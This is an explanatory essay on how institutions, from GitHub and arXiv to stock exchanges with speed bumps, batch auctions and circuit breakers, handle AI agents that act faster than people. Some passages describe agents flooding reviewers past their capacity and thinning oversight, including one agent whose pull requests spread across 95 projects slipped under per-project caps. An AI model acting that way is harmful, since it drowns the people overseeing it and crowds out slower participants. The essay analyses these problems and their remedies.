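# Norms of deference for fast AI agents in institutions built for human speed

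## What changes when one participant is much faster than the rest

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on outside systems with little human direction. Agents now trade, write software and draft applications inside institutions whose rules assume that everybody works at roughly human pace. On GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, an outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request, which somebody on the project must accept or reject. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests made by coding agents and found one developer who had opened 164 of them in three days, or about 55 a day. Without agents, the same developer had opened 176 in three years, or about one every six days. The projects receiving the pull requests went on reviewing code much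 as before.

Deference here means holding back, waiting or giving way to slower participants when one could go first or submit more. It differs from obedience to an overseer. Suppose an agent's owner tells it to apply for every flat that comes up for rent in a city. If the agent applies within a second of each listing and stops the moment its owner says so, it is perfectly obedient but not deferential. Unlike the owner, the other flat-hunters have no authority over the agent, and their interests conflict with the owner's, so following instructions well will not by itself lead the agent to give way to them.

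Obedience and deference overlap in one area, oversight, because overseeing an agent takes time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and catch their errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, observes that such rules depend on reviewers having the capacity to scrutinize what they approve, however much there is. An agent can therefore weaken oversight without disobeying anyone, by producing more than reviewers can check.

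### Being first and filling the queue

A fast participant can gain a latency advantage, which is the benefit of reacting before others to the same event, such as a price change, a ticket sale or a new bug report. In Li and colleagues' 2025 data, GitHub's Copilot agent finished half its jobs within 13 minutes, by which time a volunteer may not have read the bug report. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an analysis of markets made up of AI agents, uses high-frequency trading as the precedent and predicts that agents will interact orders of magnitude more often than people can.

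A volume advantage is the gain from submitting more items in a given time than others can, whether or not any of them arrives first. It can come from speed or from copying. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a single successful agent can work in many jobs at once. Review capacity, the number of submissions that reviewers can properly assess in a given time, then runs short. This happened to the volunteers behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, when they received a flood of security reports.

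A fast participant can act earlier and more often than others, and a remedy for one advantage may do nothing for the other. A one-second delay on every pull request takes less than a minute a day from a developer who submits 55 a day. A cap of two submissions a month doesn't stop a bot (a program that acts automatically on a shared system) from getting the one concert ticket it wants ahead of every human buyer. Some remedies even turn one advantage into the other. If the ticket seller draws lots among all requests received that day instead of serving buyers in order of arrival, arriving early no longer helps, but a participant who can enter fifty times now has fifty chances.

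### A queue with numbers

Take a desk whose reviewers can handle 10 items a day. If items arrive at random and each takes a random time to assess, which is the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time an item spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates counted per day. At 9 arrivals a day the answer is 1 day. At 9.9 it is 10 days: a tenth more work, and everyone waits ten times as long. The average number of items on the desk goes from 9 to 99. At 12 arrivals a day the formula stops applying, because there is no longer any stable average to compute. The backlog grows by 2 a day without limit, reaching about 60 items after a month and 730 after a year, at which point a new arrival has 73 days of other people's work ahead of it.

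Suppose people send 8 items a day, and each takes half a day on average. If one agent adds 1.9 items a day, the mean time rises to 10 days for everybody, though the agent supplies less than a fifth of the items. Limiting the agent to 1 item a day lowers the mean to 1 day. Holding each of its items for an hour before it joins the queue does not reduce the reviewers' load, because just as many items still arrive each day.

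A large volume of items can overload reviewers even when the items are good. In January 2023 developers merged (accepted) about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub, and the figure has since passed 90 million. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, most contributions are made in good faith, and a person still takes about as long to review one as before. Better work can also add to the load. Naito distinguishes judging an item from responding to it, and notes that a more accurate model produces more accepted outputs, each of which someone must then act on.

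Low-quality submissions do make matters worse, including for people who didn't send them. At arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers ahead of peer review, volunteer moderators check submissions. Gault (2026) quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a relatively small share of authors for submitting many poor papers and says good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that returned a paper unread because it had received more submissions than it could review.

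The model does not account for real reviewers hurrying under pressure. Naito's constraint is that the number of items times the reviewer time each one needs must stay within capacity. When it doesn't, some items go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough review. Patent offices offer some evidence: when promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

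Load per item matters for another reason. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, compiled 84 cases in which officials or credible outside sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. They classed 60% as a rise in the number of requests and 90% as a rise in complexity, with half the cases showing both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A cap on the number of letters does little about that. (The selection leans towards text that officials could recognize as machine-written, so the proportions may not hold for demand in general.)

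### The instruments

Institutions, and the builders of agents, have a fairly short list of ways to deal with a fast participant.

| Instrument | Definition | Advantage it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | A deliberate delay between the sending of a message and its processing | Latency, if the delay falls unequally |
| Batching | Collecting everything that arrives within an interval and treating it as simultaneous | Latency |
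| Rate limit | A cap on how many actions one participant may take in a period or have open at once | Volume |
| Priority rule | A rule that decides whom to serve first when several are waiting | Either |
| Reserved task | Work that a fast participant could do but that the institution or the agent's builder keeps for people | Both, within that task |
| Prior approval | A requirement to get permission, or a sponsor, before taking part | Mainly volume |
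| Fee | A charge for each submission or action | Mainly volume |
| Temporary closure | A halt to all activity, or to new submissions, for a limited time | Both, while it lasts |
| Pacing | A sender's own decision to submit no faster than the receiver can absorb | Volume |

Delaying every message equally doesn't change the order in which they arrive, so a speed bump changes who is first only if some messages bypass it or wait less. Delays can also serve purposes unrelated to order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a mandatory pause between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, to give regulators, providers and other agents more time to react.

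A priority rule can determine who bears a shortage of capacity, though it doesn't add any. The desk in the earlier example handles 10 items a day and receives 12, 8 from people and 4 from agents. If reviewers set aside an agent's item whenever a person's arrives, people wait half a day on average, as they would with no agents, and the growing backlog consists entirely of agents' items. The difficulty is knowing which items come from people and which come from agents.

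Several instruments can be used in sequence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic controls for markets of AI agents that begin by raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits on particular fast agents, and end by pausing all non-essential activity. Pacing is the only instrument in the table that the sender uses without being asked, and it requires the sender to know or guess how much the receiver can handle.

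### What to ask of a rule, and why slowing anyone needs a reason

Four questions apply to each case: whom the rule slows, who enforces it, how participants evade it, and what its drawbacks are. arXiv's October 2026 rate limit, for example, allows each submitter two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many independent papers anyone could produce, and moderators reined in the few people well above it.

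The rule slows every submitter who reaches the cap, whether or not AI wrote any of the paper. arXiv now enforces a fixed limit, whereas individual moderators previously used their discretion. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits, not to every author, and expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting, an option that a researcher working alone doesn't have.

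Caps can also fail when they apply to each project separately. In February 2026, an AI agent under the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects in two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. The agent averaged barely more than one per project, so a per-project cap would hardly have affected it. GitHub, whose own limit applies per project, acknowledges this gap. A cap also works only if one participant cannot pose as ten, and prior approval can help prevent that. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address used to be enough.

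The rule's drawback is the most contested of the four. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has restored a limit that AI had removed and set it according to how much time its volunteers have, so that human capacity now determines how much science enters the record. This overstates the rule, which caps each person's submissions but lets the total grow with the number of submitters. But a laboratory that legitimately finishes three results in a month could fairly make this complaint.

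Speed also has benefits. In financial markets, fast traders who keep their quotes current can make trading cheaper for everyone else. In software, faster work can mean earlier repairs. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a maintainer's account of using AI on a set of modules for the programming language Perl. The work produced 58 releases, closed security holes and fixed memory leaks. It also introduced some regressions, which the maintainer dealt with within days. The pace was about 27 pull requests a day, far above that of most human contributors. Because the maintainer chose that pace and reviewed every change personally, the review burden did not fall on anyone else, and a rule against speed itself would have stopped the work without protecting anyone.

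Wider access is the benefit that blunt rules most easily destroy. Many public services have stayed within capacity because their forms were hard to fill in. Reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, which Schmitz and colleagues cite as a sign of how much demand such obstacles can suppress. Fees and in-person appointments would bring the obstacles back and deter poorer and less digitally literate people most. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal courts, similarly argues that a ban on AI help with legal filings would be hard for courts to monitor and unevenly enforced, and that it would be unattractive in principle if AI lets some people obtain remedies they could not otherwise pursue.

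The obvious alternative to restricting the fast participant is to expand the institution's capacity. Schmitz and colleagues prefer this when there is time, but they expect governments to turn to fees and caps, because redesigning a service can take years, which is too slow for a surge. In a simple model by Naito, if the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years, whereas a limit that lowers the growth rate delays it far longer. The model is uncalibrated, and its pessimistic result depends on capacity growing more slowly than load. If AI reviewers let capacity grow as fast as submissions, overload never arrives. Naito replies that where a person must answer for the decision, someone still has to verify the AI reviewer's work. This reply is strong for a courtroom or a patent office but much weaker where a machine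 can check the work outright, as with a formal proof, and Naito excludes such fields from the argument.

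## Delays and pauses on stock and betting exchanges

Stock exchanges had to deal with very fast participants long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades, but software now handles nearly all of them. Some firms specialize in high-frequency trading, which means they buy and sell automatically at very high speed and try to end each day with about the same holdings they started with. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) that the change has made trading cheaper on the whole, though most of the saving had come by the mid-2000s. Firms have kept getting faster since then. They used to measure their lead over rivals in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and now measure it in microseconds (millionths) or even nanoseconds (billionths).

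### How an order book rewards the first to arrive

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Under a rule called price-time priority, the exchange fills offers with better prices first and, among offers at the same price, earlier ones first. Suppose Ann offers to sell 100 shares at $50.00, Bob later offers 200 at the same price, and Carol offers 300 at $50.01. A customer who wants to buy 150 shares gets 100 from Ann and 50 from Bob.

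A quote is an offer standing in the order book. Market makers are firms that keep quotes to both buy and sell, for instance buying at $49.95 and selling at $50.00, and earn the difference, called the spread. A narrower spread means a better price for the customer. Market makers provide liquidity, meaning that others can trade with them immediately, and whoever accepts a quote takes liquidity.

A market maker can lose money when the price moves. Suppose trading on another exchange shows that the share is worth $50.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $50.00, while ten fast traders, reacting to the same information, send orders to buy at $50.00. The exchange processes the eleven messages one at a time. If all eleven firms are equally quick, the cancellation has a 1 in 11 chance of being first. Otherwise one of the ten traders buys at $50.00 and can sell at $50.10, despite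 having the same information as the other firms. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

The market maker recovers its losses from everybody else. Suppose it charges ordinary customers *h* cents a share more than the share is worth, and serves 20 of them for every 10-cent jump in price. It breaks even when

20*h* = (10/11) × (10 − *h*)

which gives *h* ≈ 0.43 cents. A market maker too slow to win any race would need 0.48 cents, so buying equipment as fast as the snipers' hardly lowers the charge. Without sniping, competition in this simple example would push *h* down to zero.

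### Why faster machines do not end the race

If every firm in the example bought a computer ten times as fast, the cancellation would still arrive first 1 time in 11, and customers would still pay 0.43 cents. This is the core argument of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), which traces the race to exchanges both treating time as continuous and processing messages one by one. Somebody is always first, even when everyone gets the news at the same moment and has the same equipment.

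Their main example was the price gap that briefly opens between a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index, traded in Chicago, and a fund tracking the same index, traded in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from catching one hardly changed. They estimated the total profit available from this pair alone at about $75 million a year. Each firm has to spend on speed because the others do, and the spending doesn't reduce that total.

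Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders and hold an auction at regular intervals, say every tenth of a second, with all trades made at a single price. Suppose a slow market maker needs 1 millisecond to react and a sniper needs 0.1. The sniper's speed helps only if the news breaks between 1 and 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, which happens 0.9% of the time. Even then, the snipers have to bid against one another for the stale offer. They all know the share is worth $50.10, so they bid the auction price up to about that much, and the slow seller loses almost nothing.

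The drawback of batching is that no trade, and so no new price, can occur between auctions. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, emphasizes this drawback and cites Taiwan, whose stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, while the accuracy of large companies' prices changed little. However, faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Taiwan's auctions had run every 25 seconds for years, and were running every five seconds by 2014. Those intervals are at least 50 times as long as the tenth of a second in the 2015 proposal, so the switch is better evidence about slow batching than about that proposal.

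Europe's exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. European regulators found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from outside the auction, so the auctions depend on prices from the continuous market and could hardly replace it.

*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. An agent that adapts to a market may learn to race if racing is profitable, so the paper recommends that market designers remove the reward for racing instead of relying on each agent's good behavior. It is a position paper without experiments, but the history of the speed race among ordinary trading firms gives it some support.

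### What the races cost

Races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which records trades but not failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked at the UK's financial regulator, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The records contained 2.2 billion messages, according to an NBER summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The researchers counted a race when several firms tried to take or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment and some of them failed.

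Stocks of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random variations in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, or 44% under the researchers' broadest definition. These figures make it hard to defend a high-frequency trading lobbyist's earlier claim that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth.

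The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second. Together, though, race profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside races, while the average spread was just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that a design without latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is much less secure than the London measurements because it extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn.

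Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the liquidity traded in races and provided 42% of it, so on balance money flowed to them from the rest of the market. Most of the firms they beat also used computers. People trading by hand don't compete over 10 microseconds, and they bear the cost of the races mainly through wider spreads.

### IEX: everyone waits, but prices update

IEX, the Investors Exchange, is a US stock exchange that set out to attract investors by preventing sniping. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), so the coil's delay is slightly longer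 than the slowest of those trips.

IEX uses its head start to reprice pegged orders, whose prices are set to follow the best price elsewhere. By the time the snipers' orders leave the coil, the stale price has gone. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, therefore class the delay as asymmetric, although people often describe it as equal for all. The exemption covers only the exchange's own automatic repricing, so a market maker that wants to cancel an order has to send the message through the coil like anyone else.

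At first IEX gave this protection only to orders hidden from other traders. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US exchanges, let it add a publicly visible order type called D-Limit. IEX applies a published formula to prices on other exchanges to look for signs that the best price is about to change. When it finds them, it usually moves the D-Limit order's price by a penny in the owner's favor.

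In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) studied IEX's 2016 conversion from a private trading venue to a full exchange. Stocks moved over in alphabetical order by symbol, which is nearly as good as a random draw, and Hu compared those that had moved with those that had not. Trading costs fell, especially for stocks that had traded heavily on IEX before. Spreads narrowed by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3%. The effect on price accuracy was mixed.

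Hu's result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the delay. IEX had been delaying orders since 2013, before it became an exchange. Becoming an exchange also gave its visible quotes legal protection, meaning that US rules bar other exchanges from trading at prices worse than those quotes. Hu suggests that this status may explain part of the change.

### Eurex: only those who take quotes wait

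Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, chose a simpler rule in June 2019. It delayed orders that would take an existing quote but let market makers change or cancel their quotes immediately. The delay was 1 millisecond for options on German shares and 3 milliseconds for options on French shares. (An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date.) By February 2022 the rule covered all of Eurex's options on shares and stock indexes.

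French options trade in almost equal amounts on Eurex and its competitor Euronext, which had no delay, so *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) could compare the two exchanges using a year of trades. It found that advertised spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9% and that high-frequency traders, as far as trading patterns can identify them, became less active. The spreads customers actually paid fell by only 0.6%, and trading volume dropped by 5.1%.

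In options that traded on both exchanges, Eurex's spreads fell by 8.5% and the quantity on offer rose by 17.3%. But Euronext improved almost as much, with spreads down 7.2% and quantities up 23.7%. Le Moign favours the explanation that fast traders moved to Euronext and competed harder there, though something else in 2019 could also have improved both markets. In options traded only on Eurex, where competition from another exchange could not affect the results, fast traders withdrew and Le Moign found no other effect. These results suggest that the delay did no visible harm and probably did some good, though it is hard to say how much.

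### TSX Alpha: those who pay do not wait

TSX Alpha, a small Canadian stock exchange, introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in September 2015. Traders could avoid it by paying a higher fee and posting quotes with a minimum size of at least 500 shares. They could then enter and cancel those quotes immediately, while anyone who wanted to accept one had to wait.

Suppose a pension fund wants 4,000 shares, and the best offers are for 1,000 on each of four exchanges. Its software sends four orders at the same time. Three trade immediately, and the fourth is held in Alpha's delay. A fast firm whose offer on Alpha is exempt from the delay detects the three trades, infers that there is a large buyer, and cancels its offer before the fourth order arrives. The fund has to buy its last 1,000 shares at a higher price. An individual's small order, sent only to Alpha, doesn't signal a large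 buyer, so the firm is willing to fill it.

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in the data. Once orders started to arrive somewhere in the market, traders withdrew 15% of the offers shown on Alpha before the change and about two thirds after it. Institutional trading on Alpha halved. Liquidity providers there earned over a cent more per share. The fast firms among them did best and the slower ones did worse, because only fast firms could act on a few milliseconds' warning.

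Other exchanges were left with a larger share of the big, well-informed orders that are costly to trade against. Market makers there protected themselves, and spreads widened by about 0.2 cents across the Canadian market and by 0.3 to 0.45 cents in the stocks most exposed to such orders. The rule had given the fastest firms an early look at other people's trades, although it looked like protection for the slower side.

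Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that a rival study by Anderson and colleagues found the market-wide effect to be neutral or slightly positive. Alpha also changed its fees on the day the delay began and lost the legal protection of its quotes, so it is hard to attribute the market-wide effect to the delay. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Alpha with CX2, a Canadian exchange with similar fees and no delay, and found that fast firms profited more on Alpha. Their evidence that quotes vanished during the delay is stronger than their estimate of the cost to everyone else.

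Random timing made matters worse. A fund's software can plan for a fixed delay by sending its order to IEX 350 microseconds early, so that all its orders arrive together. Nobody can do that with a delay that varies from 1 to 3 milliseconds. And if each message gets its own random delay, a trader can send many copies in the hope that one gets a short delay.

A few exchanges make the rule depend on who is trading. Aequitas NEO, also Canadian, delays high-frequency traders' orders by 3 to 9 milliseconds when they take quotes. Since 2016 the European exchange Aquis has barred firms that trade for their own profit from taking quotes, though they may still provide them. One study that Aramian and Comerton-Forde review found that the ban narrowed spreads on Aquis by 11% and doubled the number of shares on offer at the best European price. It found no harm to other exchanges. Such rules require the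 exchange to know its members, which is easier when every participant is a registered firm than on a website where anyone can open an account.

### Does a delay make speed less worth buying?

Firms don't publish what they spend on speed, so Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, built a small market in a laboratory. They put 56 management students in groups of three for 32 rounds. In each round a stale quote worth 100 tokens appeared, and the student whose order arrived first won all of it, unless a computerized market maker canceled the quote first. Before trading, students could spend some of their money on a faster connection, which cut their average delay from 5 seconds to as little as half a second.

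With no speed bump, the students spent 75% of their money on speed. A bump that delayed the students and the market maker equally made no difference. When the market maker could cancel without waiting, spending fell by 20%. Each additional 2 seconds of delay reduced spending by about another 8%. Whether the delay was fixed or random made no significant difference.

The students kept buying speed because they were also racing one another. A delay that favors the market maker makes it less likely that any sniper gets the prize, but when one does, it is still the first to arrive. Batching would address the race among snipers as well. The experiment used modest stakes, students instead of professionals, and a market maker that could not change its prices, so the direction of the result is more useful than the percentage.

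### The objections, and two court cases

Fast traders are also some of the main suppliers of quotes, and research from the years when they took over market making found that they narrowed spreads. Slowing them might drive them away. But studies of bad weather suggest that the last gains in speed do little good. Aramian and Comerton-Forde recount that when rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which only a few firms can use, spreads in the wider market narrow.

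A second objection is that delays make quotes unreliable, because the price on the screen may be gone when the order arrives. Alpha's record shows that this can happen. Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders, made a related argument when it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the SEC's approval of IEX's D-Limit order. The court refused in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022).

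Citadel said that IEX's formula could not distinguish sniping from ordinary bursts of trading, such as a large investor buying on every exchange at once. The SEC replied that the formula was active for an average of only 0.007% of the day, about 1.64 seconds, yet 24% of the trading against IEX's visible quotes took place in those moments. It added that only a few firms have the equipment to target those moments, and that a large investor can avoid triggering the formula by sending its IEX order slightly early. Citadel also said that the rule affected orders it placed for ordinary investors. The SEC replied that Citadel fills those customers' orders from its own account and decides when and how to trade on exchanges.

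Citadel's supporters had a good precedent, because the SEC had earlier rejected a proposal by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay anyone taking a quote by 4 milliseconds while letting market makers cancel without delay. The D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's reasons for treating IEX differently. Cboe had offered no evidence of sniping on its exchange, its delay was about 11 times as long as IEX's, and market makers could have used it all day to change prices as they liked, whereas IEX's repricing is automatic and rarely active. Eurex runs much the same design that the SEC rejected, so regulators differ on how much discretion a delay should give market makers.

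The dispute moved to options in 2025, when the SEC approved a similar system for a new market, IEX Options. One stock can have hundreds or thousands of options, and a change in its price can make all their quotes stale at once. On IEX Options, market makers can have the exchange cancel or reprice a quote when a formula predicts that the price is about to move against them. Citadel called this an "unprecedented quote-canceling scheme", as Perera (2025) reports in *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order*. At the Eleventh Circuit hearing, its lawyer argued that the rule favored "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

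That argument has some merit. Market makers account for more than 99% of the open quotes in options, so professional firms benefit directly, and ordinary investors gain only if those firms pass on the saving. Five market makers told the SEC that sniping forced them to offer worse prices or smaller quantities. One was spending at least $10 million a year to reduce sniping, and another had left the business. The Eleventh Circuit ruled for the SEC in May 2026.

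The judges had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence before it, so neither ruling proves that the delays help investors. For options, that evidence was mostly comments from interested firms and the SEC's own experience with shares. Better evidence may come soon from IEX Options, which opened on October 2, 2026, according to its clearing house, OCC (2026). OCC also puts IEX's share of all US stock trading above 4%. Most investors' orders still go to places without such a delay. Exchanges earn fees from high-frequency traders' volume, so they have a reason not to drive those traders away.

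### A delay that a person can use

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, more than 500 times as long as IEX's delay. Betfair, a British betting exchange, has a delay long enough for people to use. Its customers bet against one another through an order book, and many bet during a match. Somebody in the stadium sees a goal several seconds before a viewer at home whose broadcast lags, and could snipe the viewer's outdated odds in the meantime.

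Betfair holds new bets for several seconds during a match, depending on the sport, but lets customers withdraw unmatched offers immediately. Eurex's rule is similar, but its delay is only 3 milliseconds. A viewer who sees a goal during Betfair's delay has time to cancel an offer by hand.

This protection makes every customer who wants to accept an offer wait, even those with no advantage, and the odds may be gone when the wait ends. The free cancellation also suits bots better than people, because a program reading a live data feed can reliably withdraw its offers after every incident. A five-second delay doesn't help a viewer whose picture is eight seconds late.

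### Pauses that give people time

Speed bumps and Betfair's hold apply to individual messages all the time, and work by making some participants wait when others don't. Trading pauses are rare, stop everyone equally, and are meant to let participants find out what is happening and decide what to do. The pause that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends before an agent's trade is of this second kind.

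The best-known example comes from the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. According to a joint staff report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate tied to recent trading volume and with no limit on price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Later research, as summarized by Aldridge, found that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

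At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to recover. Someone already watching the screen could act within five seconds but could hardly investigate anything, and some of the new buying must have come from software. Because this was a single event with nothing to compare it to, nobody can be sure that the pause caused the recovery.

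The pause also covered only the futures contract. Many individual stocks kept falling after it ended, as firms' own safety checks took their automated systems out of the market and left few buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before, and the exchanges later canceled these trades.

US regulators then extended automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, to individual stocks. From June 2010, a move of 10% within five minutes stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. Price bands replaced this rule from 2013. They block trades too far from a stock's recent average price, and trading pauses for five minutes if the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall does so again,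 and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to read the news, phone a client or switch off a faulty program.

Budish, Cramton and Shim told the CFTC that frequent batch auctions should also make small flash crashes less likely. Their theory predicts this because market makers who no longer fear sniping would offer larger quantities. A tenth of a second between auctions would give people no time to intervene, so batching could at most make pauses for human intervention less frequent.

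Circuit breakers can cause problems of their own. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the paused securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when only some of its shares were trading. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors who feared being locked in had good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of the second closure.

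## Queue priority for customers who trade at human pace

Many US options exchanges favor slower participants through the order of the queue, instead of making traders wait for a set time as a speed bump does. When several orders have the same price, these exchanges let ordinary customers trade first. A customer who averages more than 390 orders a day over a calendar month becomes a "professional" and loses that priority.

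Customer priority is much older than the 390-order test. Exchanges wanted individuals' business, so they let "public customers" trade ahead of professional firms at the same price, usually without a transaction fee. A public customer was anyone other than a broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for clients or for itself. By the mid-2000s, hedge funds and former market makers were running fast trading programs without registering as broker-dealers, so they got the priority meant for individuals. In 2006, the International Securities Exchange (ISE) proposed separating the two groups by counting their orders. The SEC (2009) approved the plan after more than two and a half years.

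### Where the number comes from

US options trade for 390 minutes a day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., so the threshold is one order a minute for the whole trading day. Someone at that level sends about 8,000 orders a month and nearly 100,000 a year.

ISE supported the threshold with a typical day's data from one of the largest brokerages for individual options traders. Of the 5,922 accounts that placed orders that day, 3,765 placed exactly one and only 17 placed more than ten. The busiest account over a full week placed 27 orders, or five to six a day, which is about a seventieth of the threshold. ISE also looked at four big online brokers' definitions of an "active trader", the strictest of which required 35 trades a quarter.

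The count is a rough test for automation because a person could hardly choose and enter an order every minute, day after day, for a month. Anyone above the threshold is almost certainly using software. But a program that sends 50 orders a day passes as an ordinary customer, as does one that reacts within microseconds but trades once a day. The test measures volume, although the priority it controls mostly matters for speed.

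ISE had argued that professional customers had the same technology and information as broker-dealers. The SEC based its decision on how often customers place orders, not on their technology. It reasoned that customers who order this often need not receive "special deference", whatever tools they use, and that those who order less often may keep it even if their tools are sophisticated. The rule is easy to apply because a broker can count orders without inspecting anyone's software.

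### One queue under different rules

Suppose a market maker, a hedge fund and an individual named Dana each offer to sell 10 contracts of the same option at $2.00. The market maker's offer arrives first, the fund's a moment later and Dana's after a minute. The fund sends 2,000 orders a day and Dana sends two. A buyer then takes 15 of these contracts.

| Rule at equal prices | Who sells | Who waits |
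|---|---|---|
| Earliest order first | Market maker 10, fund 5 | Fund with 5 left, Dana with 10 |
| All public customers first | Fund 10, Dana 5 | Dana with 5 left, market maker with 10 |
| Customers at or below 390 orders a day first | Dana 10, fund and market maker 5 between them | Fund and market maker with 15 left between them |

Customer priority without the 390-order test puts Dana ahead of the market maker but behind the fund, which is also a customer and arrived earlier. Adding the test moves her to the front. If Dana were not in the queue, the fund could trade as quickly as before. The fund can also get ahead of her by asking for less than $2.00, which gives the buyer a lower price.

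### The reasons and the objections

ISE argued that some customers could now compete with market makers on equal terms, so it was unfair for them to also have an advantage designed for people who couldn't. It added that individuals did not get the full benefit of priority while they shared it with these traders.

US law forbids exchange rules that discriminate unfairly between customers, but the SEC found that it gives no customer a right to priority. The SEC had already approved two options exchanges, BOX and NYSE Arca, that ranked orders by price and time alone. If an exchange could withhold priority from all customers, it could also withhold it from only the busiest. Like the court rulings on IEX, this decision settled what an exchange may do but not whether the rule helps individuals in practice.

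Nine of the ten letters the SEC received opposed the plan. Several writers said that active customers were still at a disadvantage to broker-dealers, who had lower costs and better information, and to market makers, who could quote on both sides of the market. The SEC replied that broker-dealers pay for registration and compliance, that market makers must keep quoting, and that a customer who wants their advantages can register too. One trader who wrote in placed about 170 orders a day and would keep her priority, because the final threshold was more than twice that.

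Other writers warned that active customers would trade less, leaving everyone with fewer offers. The SEC agreed that these customers provide valuable liquidity but held that this did not entitle them to priority, even if they could not provide the liquidity without it. That answer is legally sound, but the SEC did not estimate how much liquidity might disappear.

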